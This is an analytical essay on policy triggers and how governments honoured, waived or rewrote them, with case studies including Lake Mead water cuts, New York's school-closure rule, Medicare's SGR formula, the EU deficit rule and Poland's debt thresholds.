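In the spring of 2022 the more urgent danger was upstream at Lake Powell, which was nearing the level at which its dam can no longer generate power. In May the Interior Department decided to keep 480,000 acre-feet in Lake Powell that would otherwise have flowed to Lake Mead. The states had asked that this not count against them, and the department agreed to calculate Lake Mead's level as if the water had arrived.

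That August the adjusted forecast for 1 January 2023 was 1,047.61 feet, which was below 1,050, so the second stage took effect. Arizona's cut rose to 592,000 acre-feet, Nevada's to 25,000 and Mexico's to 104,000. The adjustment had added 480,000 acre-feet, or about six feet at that lake level, so without it the forecast would have been roughly 1,041 feet. California would then have had to make its first cut, of 200,000 acre-feet a year, because the 2019 plan required it to start giving up water at 1,045 feet.

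A decent argument for the adjustment is that without it, an emergency measure at one dam would have set off penalties at another, and states that agreed to protect Lake Powell would have borne the burden twice. The water still existed and would come downstream eventually. But the 1,045-foot threshold is based on how much water Lake Mead holds, and this water was not in it. The earlier test of imagining the reverse also applies. If the department had sent 480,000 extra acre-feet down from Lake Powell and lifted Lake Mead above a threshold, it is unclear whether it would have subtracted that water and imposed the cut anyway. Either way, the department changed the calculation when the lake was near the threshold, so the adjustment was a redefinition. The fairest summary of 2022 is that the government honoured the trigger at 1,050 feet and redefined it at 1,045.

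The tiers were also too small. Circle of Blue's *Shrinking reservoirs trigger deeper water cuts for Lower Colorado River* (2021) had already reported doubts that the first cuts would halt the lake's decline. In June 2022 Camille Touton, who ran the Bureau of Reclamation, told the states that the river needed 2 to 4 million acre-feet of further savings in 2023. The second stage of cuts took about 617,000 acre-feet from Arizona and Nevada together. The states negotiated for most of a year under the threat of federally imposed cuts, and in May 2023 Arizona, California and Nevada offered to save 3 million acre-feet by the end of 2026, with the federal government paying for 2.3 million of it. No threshold required these savings, which were in addition to the tiers. The forecasts for the next three years stayed between 1,050 and 1,075 feet, so the first stage of cuts applied each year.

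The 2007 guidelines expire at the end of 2026. In each of the next two years, the three states will share a fixed 6.25 million acre-feet, which is 1.25 million less than their usual 7.5 million. That reduction is more than twice what the first stage took from Arizona and Nevada. The states' supply in those years will no longer depend on the August forecast.

### New York's 3 per cent rule

On 31 July 2020 Bill de Blasio, then mayor of New York City, promised that schools would reopen in the autumn only if fewer than 3 per cent of the city's coronavirus tests were coming back positive. The figure that day was 1 per cent, and it had been below 3 since 10 June. De Blasio said he meant the limit to show both rigour and belief that the city could meet it (New York City Mayor's Office, *Mayor de Blasio Holds Media Availability*, 2020). The reopening plan that the New York City Department of Education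 sent to the state included a matching trigger, which required all schools to close if the seven-day average was "equal to or more than 3%".

Kim and Cruz (2020) reported for the news site Gothamist that by 16 November the average was 2.8 per cent and officials had revised the previous day's reading upwards. On the morning of 18 November the average was exactly 3.00 per cent, which met the threshold only because the rule included the words "equal to". City officials rechecked the number and talked to the state for about five hours before de Blasio announced that schools would close the next day.

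It was easy to dispute whether the city had crossed the 3 per cent line, and when. The city dated each test by the day someone took it and the state by a later date, and a reporter told de Blasio that the governor, Andrew Cuomo, had put the city's rate at 2.5 per cent that same day. Results also kept arriving after each morning's count, so another reporter asked whether the city had reached 3 per cent the week before. De Blasio conceded that later results changed the numbers, but said the city had decided to go by whatever figure it had each morning. This convention was imperfect, but it settled the matter by giving a single answer on a single day.

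There were also good reasons not to close. Richard Carranza, who ran the school system, said at the same briefing that only 0.19 per cent of tests in schools were positive, and the mayor's health advisers admitted to an intense debate about the threshold. The state's limit for closing schools was 9 per cent, and restaurants and gyms were still open, as Chalkbeat's *NYC school buildings will shut down Thursday* (2020) pointed out. De Blasio closed the schools anyway, saying the city had set a clear standard and needed to stick to it.

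Nobody had written down how the schools would reopen. Asked why, de Blasio said that when the city made the rule, "this day seemed far off". The mayor abandoned the 3 per cent rule on 29 November, 11 days after applying it, following what Chalkbeat's *NYC elementary school students can head back to buildings Dec. 7* (2020) called intense pushback. The seven-day average was then 3.9 per cent. The city did not set another citywide threshold. Each open school would test 20 per cent of its pupils every week instead of every month, and the city would close classrooms or buildings individually. On 7 December, with the average at 4.98 per cent, 850 school buildings reopened for younger children, while middle and high schools stayed remote.

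The closure itself passes the strict test, because the city acted on the day the number it had promised to use reached the threshold. The city then repealed the rule. The rule had no end date, so reopening did not cut short any stated term.

It is harder to tell whether the city had learned something or lost its nerve. The low infection rate in schools was a serious reason to stop using a citywide figure, and it was new evidence since July, when no big American school system had tried reopening. But the mayor and his advisers already had that evidence on 18 November. If the city had changed the rule in October, when schools were open and the average was further below the threshold, the change would have looked much more like learning. On the day the schools reopened, the city also dropped the single-day positivity rate from the indicators it published each morning. A reporter asked whether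 officials were moving the goalposts. The health commissioner, Dave Chokshi, had explained that weekends, holidays and weather distorted the daily figure, but they had distorted it all year.

### What the honoured cases have in common

A gradual approach to the threshold did not stop any of these triggers from working. New York exactly reached its threshold, and Switzerland missed its last target by two percentage points. In both places, as on the Colorado River, officials had agreed beforehand which number would count and published it on a fixed schedule. Cuadrilla's tremors followed no schedule, but each was a separate event with its own magnitude. So nobody had to decide when a slow change had crossed the threshold. The two disputes, over the tremor of 19 October and the water held in Lake Powell, were about what to count.

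The responsible bodies could also act immediately. The Swiss levy rose on a date already set in the ordinance, the Bureau of Reclamation applied a table, Cuadrilla turned off its pumps, and New York had remote lessons ready, though not enough devices for every pupil. None needed a new law or the agreement of the people who would be worse off.

The cases differ most in how large a burden each crossing imposed and who bore it. A Swiss household paid a few more centimes for a litre of oil, and Cuadrilla lost 18 hours at a time. The water cuts were a far heavier burden, but Arizona had known about the 1,075-foot line for 14 years, and forecasts gave warning of each stage. New York's rule had only one step, from open schools to closed ones. The families of some 300,000 children who had chosen to attend in person got a day's notice, and the city dropped the rule within two weeks. The impatient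 water board described earlier would have behaved in much the same way, accepting small burdens and resisting a large one.

The rules also ended in different ways. Switzerland and the Colorado River states gave up their triggers but kept the consequences, which were a levy of 120 francs in Switzerland and a smaller share of the river for the states. England replaced a series of short halts with a moratorium. Only New York began to undo the consequence when it dropped the trigger, and it did so while the indicator was still rising.

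## Triggers that were waived, suspended or repealed

New York City closed its schools under a threshold rule and later dropped the rule. Governments that waive a trigger acknowledge that the threshold was crossed but do not apply the consequence.

Some rules have an escape clause, such as the governor's power to suspend the reservoir cut in a food emergency. Anyone who uses such a clause must publicly claim that its stated condition holds, and the cut returns when the emergency ends. If the board votes without such a clause to skip this year's cut because farmers are in trouble, it is improvising an override. The vote may be legal, but nothing limits how often the board can repeat it. Escape clauses are harder to distinguish from improvised overrides when the clause is vague, or when the people who want relief also decide whether they qualify.

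### Medicare's payment formula

Medicare, the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some disabled people, pays doctors from a price list. Each service is assigned points for the time and resources it takes, and a single dollar figure, the conversion factor, turns points into money. The list controls the price of each service but not how many services doctors provide, so in 1997 Congress tied the yearly change in the conversion factor to a trigger called the Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR). *Medicare Physician Payment Updates and the Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR) System*, a report by CRS, the research service of the US Congress, describes how the trigger worked.

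1. Officials set a spending target that started in April 1996 and grew each year with doctors' fees, the number of patients, national output per head and changes in the law.
2. They compared the target with what Medicare had actually spent on doctors' services since the same date.
3. If the totals matched, fees rose in line with doctors' costs. If spending was below the target, fees rose faster. If it was above, fees rose more slowly or fell, until the savings made up the excess.
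4. This correction could add at most 3 percentage points in a year and take away at most 7.

Spending stayed under the target at first, and the formula raised fees by 5.5 per cent in 2000 and 5.0 per cent in 2001, more than twice the rise in doctors' costs. Then the economy slowed while spending on doctors grew faster. Spending passed the target in 2002 according to CRS, or in 2001 according to *Reforming physician fee schedule updates* (2025) by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare. The formula required a fee cut of 4.8 per cent for 2002, and the cut took effect.

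Medicare's SGR formula required another cut in physician payments for 2003, but Congress replaced it with an increase and blocked every later cut. CRS's *The Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR) and Medicare Physician Payments* (2015) lists 17 laws that overrode the formula between 2003 and April 2014, some for as long as two years and some for a single month. Three times in 2010, an override expired before the president signed the next one.

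| Cut due | Size required by the formula | What doctors got |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 4.8% | the cut |
| 2003 | 4.4% | a 1.4% rise |
| 2005 | 3.3% | a 1.5% rise |
| 2007 | 5.0% | no change |
| January 2008 | 10.1% | a 0.5% rise |
| January 2010 | 21.3% | no change, then a 2.2% rise from June |
| January 2012 | 27.4% | no change |
| January 2013 | 26.5% | no change |
| January 2014 | 20.1% | a 0.5% rise |

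The cuts grew because cancelling one did not cancel the overspending that had triggered it. At first the 7-point limit kept each new cut modest, so an override only lengthened the time doctors would need to repay the excess. From December 2006 Congress wrote into each override that the next calculation should proceed as if the override had never happened. Suppose fees stood at 100 in 2006 and the formula would have cut them to 95 in 2007. Doctors still received 100, but the calculation for 2008 started from 95 and took off a further 5.4 per cent or so to reach 89.9, which is the 10.1 per cent cut in the table.

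This drafting made delay look cheap because the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills, has to assume that current law will take effect. It therefore assumed that fees would drop steeply as soon as each override ended. In July 2012 it estimated that a one-year override would cost $18.5 billion over ten years and that a ten-year freeze in fees would cost $273.3 billion. The impatient water board's cut cost the same 100 million however long it waited, but Congress's waivers kept enlarging the cut it faced, so its case for waiting got stronger every year.

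Officials also changed the indicator. In 2003 Congress replaced yearly economic growth with its ten-year average, and from 2010 Medicare excluded the cost of drugs that doctors administer. When recalculated without the drugs, spending first passed its cumulative target in early 2005, three years after the only payment cut that doctors ever took. These changes reduced the excess but did not remove it.

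The last override expired at the end of March 2015. On 14 April, according to the Congressional Record, Mitch McConnell, then the Senate majority leader, warned colleagues that cuts of 21 per cent to doctors' fees would begin at midnight. The Senate voted to repeal the formula, and the president signed the repeal two days later. CBO's *H.R. 2, Medicare Access and CHIP Reauthorization Act of 2015* (2015) estimated that the law would add $141 billion to federal deficits over 11 years. The law also waived the separate pay-as-you-go rule that would have counted this cost against Congress. According to *Legislative Bulletin H.R. 2* (2015), a briefing for House Republicans, some supporters argued that the repeal had no true cost because the formula had never been put into place. In fact, the formula had set doctors' fees until 2002, but Congress had overridden every cut after that.

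### Whether the Medicare cuts deserved to be waived

Waiving a trigger can be the right decision if the consequence is bad policy, and the SGR is one of the best examples. Its target was national, so a surgeon who avoided unnecessary operations took the same cut as one who didn't, and could recover lost income only by doing more. MedPAC staff members Boccuti, Hayes and Bloniarz concluded in a 2011 presentation, *Moving forward from the Sustainable Growth Rate system*, that the formula had failed to restrain the volume of services and might have increased it. The formula also did the most harm to specialties that could not easily raise their volume.

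The reason was hardly new, though. Medicare's formula before the SGR also used national targets that gave an individual doctor little reason to limit services, and by MedPAC's account policymakers had grown dissatisfied with it before 1997. Congress also let the SGR's large payment increases of 2000 and 2001 stand, then objected when the same formula produced cuts. If Congress had simply concluded that the formula was bad, it would have had as much reason to stop the increases.

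The other main argument is that doctors whose fees fall may stop taking Medicare patients. MedPAC found that doctors' costs outgrew their Medicare fees by a little over one percentage point a year from 2001 to 2020, a period that includes the one cut that took effect. Over those years, older patients' access to care remained at least as good as that of privately insured people. In a 2021 survey, 89 per cent of office doctors who were accepting new patients took people on Medicare and 88 per cent took the privately insured, although private insurers paid far more. This suggests that a cut of 3 or 4 per cent in the early years would have done little harm, but it doesn't show what a cut of 27 per cent would do, because nobody has tried one.

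The defence is good for the later cuts, which earlier waivers had made much larger, but weak for the 2003 cut. It also justifies replacing the formula better than overriding it 17 times. In 2011 MedPAC proposed a replacement, described in its *Medicare Sustainable Growth Rate System*, that would have frozen primary care fees for ten years and cut other fees by 5.9 per cent a year for three years before holding them level. Congress chose small fixed increases instead.

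After the long delay, repeal in 2015 cost less than the $177.4 billion that CBO had estimated in 2007 for a ten-year freeze, because spending on doctors had unexpectedly slowed. Although Congress kept cancelling the cuts, Boccuti and colleagues credit the formula with keeping up fiscal pressure on fees, which rose by only about 9 per cent in total from 2003 to 2014.

Congress kept patching Medicare payments to doctors after the formula ended. It added one-year increases to the fixed schedule for each year from 2021 to 2024, and another of 2.5 per cent for 2026. AMA's *MedPAC signals need to bolster Medicare physician payments* (2026), from the main doctors' association, criticises the expiry of that increase in 2027. Under the law as it stood in March 2026, payments would fall in 2027 by 1.7 per cent for some doctors and 2.2 per cent for the rest, according to the Texas Medical Association's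 *Latest MedPAC Report to Congress Aims to Mitigate Pending Cuts* (2026).

### American deficit triggers

Congress also attached a trigger to the federal deficit in the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act of 1985, which set deficit targets that fell each year, reaching zero in 1991. If forecasts put the deficit too far above the target, the president had to order a "sequester", an automatic cut, half of it from defence, spread evenly across all programmes that the act did not exempt. An escape clause let Congress suspend the procedure in a war or a recession.

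The first sequester came in 1986. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Origins of the Sequester*, it was the only significant one until 2013. In July 1986 the Supreme Court struck down the mechanism because it let an officer of Congress compel the president to act. Congress repaired the mechanism and moved the targets in 1987. CRS's *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002* (2011) lists the old and new targets in billions of dollars.

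| Fiscal year | Target set in 1985 | Target set in 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 108 | 144 |
| 1989 | 72 | 136 |
| 1990 | 36 | 100 |
| 1991 | 0 | 64 |
| 1992 | none | 28 |
| 1993 | none | 0 |

In October 1990 the White House budget office forecast a deficit of $147.3 billion for 1991. Under the new targets, this required cutting non-exempt programmes by about a third. President George H. W. Bush and congressional leaders instead negotiated a plan to reduce deficits by $500 billion over five years, and dropped the new targets too. Neither the revision nor the repeal relied on the escape clause. Phil Gramm, one of the three senators, said later that nobody had meant the sequester to happen and that its purpose was to force a compromise. By that standard 1990 was a success, since the plan was meant to save an average of $100 billion a year, compared with $83 billion from the sequester. But Congress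 had redefined the trigger once and then repealed it rather than follow the rule as written.

A sequester did take effect in 2013. Under the Budget Control Act of 2011, a congressional committee was to find $1.5 trillion in savings over ten years, and automatic cuts would follow if no law saved at least $1.2 trillion. No such law passed. According to CRS's *The Budget Control Act* (2019), Congress postponed the cuts from January to March 2013 and reduced them by $24 billion. The threshold was a deadline, so nobody could argue about whether it had passed, and preventing the cuts required a new law that the parties could not agree on.

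Congress then raised the spending caps for every year from 2014 to 2021, through laws passed in 2013, 2015, 2018 and 2019. The caps for defence and for other programmes each rose by $22 billion in 2014, and by $90 billion and $78 billion respectively in 2020. Each law also extended a separate set of cuts, to programmes such as Medicare that do not need Congress to approve their funding each year. Those cuts were due to end in 2021, but by 2019 their end date was 2029. Congress was accepting immediate relief in return for savings several years away, the same bargain that appealed to the impatient water board. The cuts were small, at most 2 per cent for Medicare, and have stayed in force except for a suspension of the Medicare cut during the pandemic. The government ordered them again for 2026.

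The Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act of 2010 has never produced a spending cut. The White House budget office keeps two running tallies, called scorecards, of how much new tax and benefit laws add to the deficit, averaged over five years and over ten. If either shows a debit for the coming year when a session of Congress ends, the president must order a sequester large enough to remove it. *Budgetary Effects Excluded or Eliminated from the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Scorecards* (CRS, 2026) adds up the amounts Congress has kept off the scorecards or erased from them. From 2010 to 2025 the ten-year total was $17.07 trillion. Exemptions written into the 2010 act, chiefly for emergencies, account for $2.40 trillion, or 14 per cent. Congress removed the rest case by case, exempting $7.83 trillion through clauses in the laws that added to the deficit and erasing $6.85 trillion that the budget office had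 already entered.

According to Lynch (2026), a specialist at CRS, in December 2022 Congress postponed the PAYGO debits for 2023 and 2024 to 2025, and in December 2024 it cancelled them by setting the scorecards to zero. The tax law of July 2025 added new debits to the scorecards. The *2025 Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act Annual Report* (2026), from OMB, the White House budget office, records a debit of $529 billion for each of the next five years, followed by an entry that subtracts the same amount. The administration thought the required counting method was wrong and calculated that the tax law saved money, but it still entered the debit, so this was a waiver rather than a redefinition. *OMB Confirms Congressional Punt on PAYGO*, from CRFB, a group that campaigns for lower deficits, puts the cancelled sequester at up to $200 billion.

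Erasing the debit needed 60 votes in the Senate, more than the Republicans had. Romina Boccia of the Cato Institute pointed out in the Washington Examiner's *Congress used government funding bill to 'erase' $3.4 trillion in deficits* that this is why the clause went into a government funding bill in November 2025. A 60-vote requirement does little to protect a trigger when neither party wants the consequence.

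### The debt limit

The federal debt limit is a cap on how much the US Treasury may borrow. When the debt reaches the limit, the Treasury can use accounting measures to keep paying its bills for some months, after which it would be unable to pay them all. Congress has always acted in time, nearly 80 times since 1960 by the Treasury's count. It has usually raised the limit, and in recent years it has often suspended it until a set date. In July 2025 it raised the limit by $5 trillion, to $41.1 trillion.

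It would be a mistake to count increases in the US debt limit as broken promises, because the limit requires no particular policy when the debt reaches it. Congress has already passed the tax and spending laws that make the borrowing necessary, and refusing to raise the limit would repeal none of them. It would only leave bondholders, soldiers and pensioners unpaid. Nobody could sensibly accept that result, so the limit does little to restrain borrowing.

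The debt limit forces a vote, and members of Congress have used that vote to get other budget rules passed. The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, its 1987 revision, the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act and the Budget Control Act all passed in connection with increases in the debt limit. The 2025 increase, by contrast, was part of the same tax law that put a $529 billion debit on the pay-as-you-go scorecard.

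### The European Union's 3 per cent rule

EU governments agreed in the 1990s to keep their deficits below 3 per cent of GDP. A country that exceeds the limit enters an "excessive deficit procedure". The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes each step and the member states' finance ministers vote on it. The steps start with a recommendation and can lead to a formal notice and, for countries that use the euro, a fine.

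Germany had pressed hardest for strict enforcement. When its deficit neared the EU limit in early 2002, the finance ministers declined to send it an early warning. By mid-2003 both Germany and France were in the excessive deficit procedure, and that autumn the Commission proposed moving them to the next step, closer to fines. On 25 November 2003 the proposal failed to win enough votes. The ministers instead adopted conclusions that held the procedure "in abeyance" in return for promises from the two countries.

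The Commission sued, and in July 2004 the EU's Court of Justice annulled those conclusions. The court held that ministers could withhold the votes that the Commission's proposal needed, but could not invent an alternative to the procedure. The ruling did not oblige anyone to carry out the consequence. In 2005 governments loosened the rule itself by allowing longer deadlines and more mitigating factors.

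After the euro debt crisis, EU governments tried to make fines for excessive deficits automatic. Under rules from 2011, a fine recommended by the Commission would take effect unless a large majority of ministers voted against it. In July 2016 the ministers agreed that Spain and Portugal had not done enough to reduce their deficits, which exposed them to fines of up to 0.2 per cent of GDP, or about €2 billion for Spain. But the rules also let the Commission recommend a smaller fine, or none, in exceptional circumstances or at the country's reasoned request. Both countries made such a request, the Commission recommended no fine, and the ministers accepted. Because the rules made it hard for ministers to block a fine, the reluctance to impose one appeared earlier, when the Commission decided what to recommend.

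Since 2020 the EU has mostly relied on escape clauses. In March 2020 it activated a general clause for severe economic downturns, which let every member depart from the normal path of adjustment. The clause was due to lapse after 2022, but governments kept it for another year because of the war in Ukraine. It ended in 2023, whereas the override of 2003 had no end date. In July 2024 ministers opened deficit procedures against seven countries, including France and Italy, though no country has yet paid a fine for an excessive deficit. Rules that took effect in 2024 keep the 3 per cent limit and add a clause for individual countries, which the Commission offered in 2025 to any government that wanted to spend more on defence. It covers up to 1.5 per cent of GDP a year until 2028, and by late 2025 sixteen governments, including Germany's, had permission to use it. Because it lasts four years and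 covers a foreseeable expense, it looks more like a new budget rule than an emergency measure.

### Germany's emergency brake

On 3 March 2021 Chancellor Angela Merkel and the leaders of Germany's 16 states agreed to reopen parts of public life, with an "emergency brake" in case infections rose. The earlier lockdown rules would return in any region where the seven-day total of new coronavirus cases stayed above 100 per 100,000 people for three days in a row.

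The national figure passed 100 less than three weeks later. The agreement had legal force only where states wrote it into their own regulations, and several did not apply it as agreed. Brandenburg at first redefined the trigger by setting its brake at 200. Berlin and North Rhine-Westphalia let shops stay open to customers with a negative test. The wide availability of rapid tests was an argument for this, but the leaders had known about the tests when they signed. Merkel criticised the states on television at the end of March.

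The federal parliament then took away state leaders' power to waive the brake. A law in force from 23 April applied the same threshold of 100 nationwide, with night curfews and limits on private meetings, and closed classrooms at 165. The restrictions began automatically two days after a district's third day above the threshold, using figures from the national public health institute. The law came a month late, when the national figure was above 160. Infections peaked within days of it taking effect, too soon for the law to be the only reason they fell. It expired on 30 June.

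### Canada's exit from the Kyoto Protocol

Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, Canada promised that its greenhouse gas emissions from 2008 to 2012 would average 6 per cent below their 1990 level. A country that missed its target would have to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus 30 per cent. By 2009 Canada's emissions were about 17 per cent above the 1990 level, and the gap was too wide to close with domestic cuts. In December 2011 Peter Kent, the environment minister, put the cost of complying at 14 billion Canadian dollars, mostly for buying other countries' emission credits, and announced that Canada would leave the protocol.

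Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country that missed its emissions target had to make up the shortfall, plus 30 per cent, in the next period. The treaty also allowed any member to withdraw on a year's notice. Canada's withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, sixteen days before the first period ended, so the treaty's compliance body never ruled on whether Canada had missed its target. Canada in effect waived the penalty for itself, without asking permission or breaking a rule. It may not even have needed to leave. Japan and Russia stayed in the treaty but refused to accept targets for the next period, and without a new target the extra 30 per cent had nothing to apply to.

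## Triggers whose threshold or measure was rewritten

A government can avoid admitting that a threshold has been crossed by rewriting the rule so that the same reading no longer requires the same action. It can move the threshold, change how it calculates the indicator, or change the required action. The water authority, for instance, could replace the 20 per cent cut with a duty to publish a plan for saving water.

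Rewriting the consequence is close to waiving it, but the change lasts into later years. A waived cut stays in the rule and falls due again next September, whereas the rewritten rule requires only the plan from the authority, however low the lake gets. Any of these changes is easier to make, and harder to notice, when the threshold is described in words, as with the AI capability thresholds that some developers have reworded.

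A rewritten threshold or measure may still be an improvement. The questions for telling learning from backsliding are whether the reason for the change is new, whether every change loosens the rule, and whether the authority would have made the same change if the indicator had been moving the other way.

### Poland's debt thresholds

Poland's constitution caps public debt at 60 per cent of GDP. In 1998 parliament attached triggers at lower debt levels to the government's budget to keep debt from reaching the cap. Tyniewicki (2014), in *Prawna ocena wyłączenia obowiązywania I progu ostrożnościowego w ustawie o finansach publicznych*, describes the version in force in 2013.

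| Debt as a share of GDP | What the next budget had to do |
|---|---|
| Above 50%, up to 55% | Keep the deficit no larger, relative to revenue, than in the current budget |
| Above 55%, below 60% | Have no deficit, or one small enough to bring down the Treasury's debt relative to GDP |

In 2008 the government had proposed another trigger at 47 per cent, roughly the level of debt at the time. Parliament dropped the idea.

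Debt was 52.7 per cent of GDP at the end of 2012, so the trigger at 50 per cent applied. At first the government complied, planning a deficit of 11.9 per cent of revenue for 2013, the same as in the 2012 budget. Then the economy slowed, and the government cut its revenue forecast by 23.7 billion zloty. On 17 July 2013 it sent parliament a bill suspending the trigger until the end of the year. Parliament completed its work on the bill in nine days, without the central bank's opinion, which Tyniewicki argues the law required. The government could then raise the planned deficit by almost 16 billion zloty, to 18.7 per cent of revenue.

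The suspension was a waiver, which parliament made permanent in November 2013 by abolishing the consequence that applied at 50 per cent and replacing it with a new spending rule.

The government's stated reason was that cutting the deficit during a slowdown would deepen the slowdown. The Polish Ministry of Finance's *The Public Finance Sector Debt Management Strategy in the years 2014-2017* (2013) adds that the old restrictions bound only the state budget and left out the rest of the public sector. Both objections are sensible, but neither was new. It was already foreseeable in 1998 that a rule limiting deficits when debt is high would be most painful in a slump. Tyniewicki thinks the real reason was that the government had overestimated its revenue. The suspension also covered only the year in which the government needed it, and a government with falling debt would probably not have asked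 for such a law.

The new spending rule is more plausibly a case of learning. It covered much more of the public sector, took the economic forecast into account and helped to implement an EU directive on national budget rules. In *Aligning the Stabilizing Expenditure Rule to the European Union Fiscal Framework*, an International Monetary Fund staff report, Lam, Adan and colleagues (2024) credit it with helping to reduce debt before the pandemic.

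Meanwhile debt was approaching the 55 per cent trigger. The finance ministry expected it to reach 54.8 per cent at the end of 2013. The figure used for the trigger was 54.0 per cent, because parliament had recently added a separate calculation that used the year's average exchange rates and subtracted money already borrowed for the following year. On this calculation the ministry saw no danger of debt crossing the threshold.

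Debt then fell sharply because of a change to pensions. Since 1999 part of each worker's contributions had gone into private pension funds, and the state had borrowed to replace that money in its own pension system. The ministry estimated that this borrowing had added 17.5 per cent of GDP to public debt by the end of 2012. The funds held a large share of the resulting government bonds. In February 2014 the state took over 51.5 per cent of the savings in the funds, mostly as Treasury bonds, and cancelled the bonds. In return it credited the savers with claims on the state pension system.

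The Treasury had owed this money to the pension funds, and now the state owed it to future pensioners. Poland's definition of public debt includes bonds but not pension promises, so measured debt fell by 130.2 billion zloty. According to the Polish Ministry of Finance, debt would otherwise have risen by 50 billion over the first three quarters of 2014. Debt ended the year at 47.9 per cent of GDP. Officials at Lake Mead in 2022 had changed the measure in a different way, by counting water that was not in the lake.

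There was a real argument for the transfer. Much of the debt existed only because the 1999 reform had turned future pension promises, which were not counted as debt, into bonds, which were. Cancelling the bonds reversed that. But if the new figure measured less, the thresholds should have come down too, as credit rating agencies said at the time. IntelliNews' *Poland to use four security thresholds in public debt-to-GDP ratio* reported that the government lowered the two thresholds in the new spending rule by seven percentage points, to 43 and 48 per cent, but left the older trigger, which requires a balanced budget or falling debt, at 55. The partial adjustment suggests the government wanted more than room to borrow, since otherwise it would have left all the thresholds alone. Still, debt was now about seven points further from triggering the most painful consequence, even though the wording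 of that rule had not changed.

Later governments found other ways to keep spending out of the indicator. Lam and colleagues describe exemptions, ad hoc amendments and funds outside the budget, many of them after the pandemic. At the end of 2012, debt was 2.9 percentage points of GDP higher by the EU's broader definition than by Poland's. Rzeczpospolita's *Finanse Polski pod presją. Próg 55 proc. PKB jest niebezpiecznie blisko* (2026) gives forecasts for the end of 2027 in which the gap is 13.5 points and debt by the EU's definition is 70.6 per cent of GDP.

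Even the narrow measure is near the 55 per cent threshold again. The finance ministry expects 54.8 per cent for 2027, or 55.9 per cent if the government uses its full deficit limits. According to Bankier.pl's *Próg 55 proc. długu coraz bliżej* (2026), the government's debt strategy allows for a crossing in 2028, with the consequences starting in 2030. Rzeczpospolita describes changing the rule as the politically easiest option, although the president could block it and economists warn that investors would not be fooled.

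### Germany's sector limits

Germany's Climate Protection Act of 2019 gave transport, buildings, industry and other sectors their own yearly limits on greenhouse gas emissions. Each spring the environment agency published the previous year's emissions, and an independent panel, the Expert Council on Climate Issues, checked them. If a sector had exceeded its limit, the ministry responsible had three months to present an "immediate programme" of measures to bring it back on course.

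This trigger was well designed in most respects, because it had a yearly figure, an outside assessor and a named ministry that had to act. Its weakness was that a breach led only to a programme. Transport and buildings both exceeded their limits for 2021. Jungle World, a weekly newspaper, reports that the Expert Council judged the transport ministry's programme ineffective and that the ministry never carried it out. Several sectors exceeded their limits again for 2022. Environmental groups sued, and in November 2023 the higher administrative court for Berlin and Brandenburg ruled that the government had to adopt immediate programmes for transport and buildings.

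In mid-April 2024, ecomento's *Expertenrat für Klimafragen bestätigt erneute Zielverfehlung für Verkehr* (2024) reported that transport emitted 146 million tonnes in 2023, about a tenth more than the 133 million the law allowed. On 26 April the Bundestag, the federal parliament, amended the law, and the new version took effect in July, when the transport ministry's next programme was due.

| | Before the amendment | After it |
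|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Each sector's emissions last year | Projected emissions of all sectors together up to 2030 |
| Threshold | The sector's limit for the year | The sum of the yearly limits |
| When action falls due | After one miss | After projections show a miss two years running |
| Who must act | The ministry responsible for the sector | The government as a whole |

The parties in the governing coalition defended the change differently. The liberal FDP, which held the transport ministry, argued in *Klimaschutz wird schnell, effizient und kostengünstig* (2024) that the old law had forced each sector to meet its limit whatever the cost, for example through a driving ban, even if another sector could cut emissions more cheaply. The Greens stressed in *KSG und Solarpaket* (2024) that Germany's overall targets stayed the same, at 65 per cent below the 1990 level by 2030 and 88 per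 cent by 2040, and that officials would keep monitoring each sector.

Critics replied that a sector limit matters only if somebody has to act on it. Deutsche Umwelthilfe, one of the environmental groups that had sued, predicted in its *Kurzbriefing zur KSG-Novelle* (2024) that shared responsibility would lead to finger-pointing and delay, and that the sector figures would have no more force than friendly recommendations. Greenpeace and others challenged the amended act in the Constitutional Court, and Greenpeace's *Verfassungsbeschwerde* argued that the weaker rules violated people's future freedoms.

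Flachsland, Edenhofer and Zwar (2024) argue in *Not a Disaster, but a Missed Opportunity* that many critics had overestimated how well the immediate programmes could enforce the targets. The transport ministry's record supports them, since it had already submitted a useless programme and carried on. But by April 2024 the court had ruled against the government, which would have made further evasion harder.

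Legislators already knew in 2019 that some sectors could cut emissions more cheaply than others, but they chose separate limits so that each ministry would answer for its own sector's emissions. In 2021, after a Constitutional Court ruling, parliament tightened the targets and brought climate neutrality forward from 2050 to 2045. In 2024 it loosened the means of enforcing those targets.

There is evidence that the government would have made the change anyway. The coalition agreement of November 2021 promised a combined test over several years, before official figures showed that transport had missed its limit, so the new calculation was not invented in 2024 to rescue the transport ministry. The timing of the vote did rescue the ministry, though, and transport gained from the pooling because other sectors, above all electricity, were below their limits. The coalition seems to have adopted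 a design it sincerely preferred and also escaped an obligation it had failed to meet.

On 24 July 2024, days after the amended act took effect, the Expert Council found that, under the government's projections, Germany would exceed its 2021 to 2030 allowance under the EU's separate limits for transport, buildings, farming and some other sources. Bundesregierung's *Bericht über die vom Expertenrat für Klimafragen festgestellte Überschreitung der Vorgaben* (2024) is the report to parliament that the act then required. The act did not require an immediate cut in emissions in response to the finding.

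### Covid alert levels

In November 2020 South Korea adopted an alert system with five levels, numbered 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3. Level 3 would close many businesses and ban gatherings of ten or more people. One criterion for Level 3 was an average of 800 new cases a day over a week.

The government had already been reluctant to follow the scale. On 29 November it kept the Seoul area at Level 2, and Inquirer's *S. Korea decides against tightening rules amid third wave* (2020) reported that it had "once again defied its own COVID-19 blueprint". Two weeks later the country recorded 1,030 cases in a day, and The Diplomat (2020) wrote that the government should now have moved to Level 3 under its own guidelines. But The Dissolve's *Limit of four to continue into the New Year* gives that week's average as 720, still below the criterion. When cases rise gradually, the daily count and the weekly average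 cross the threshold at different times.

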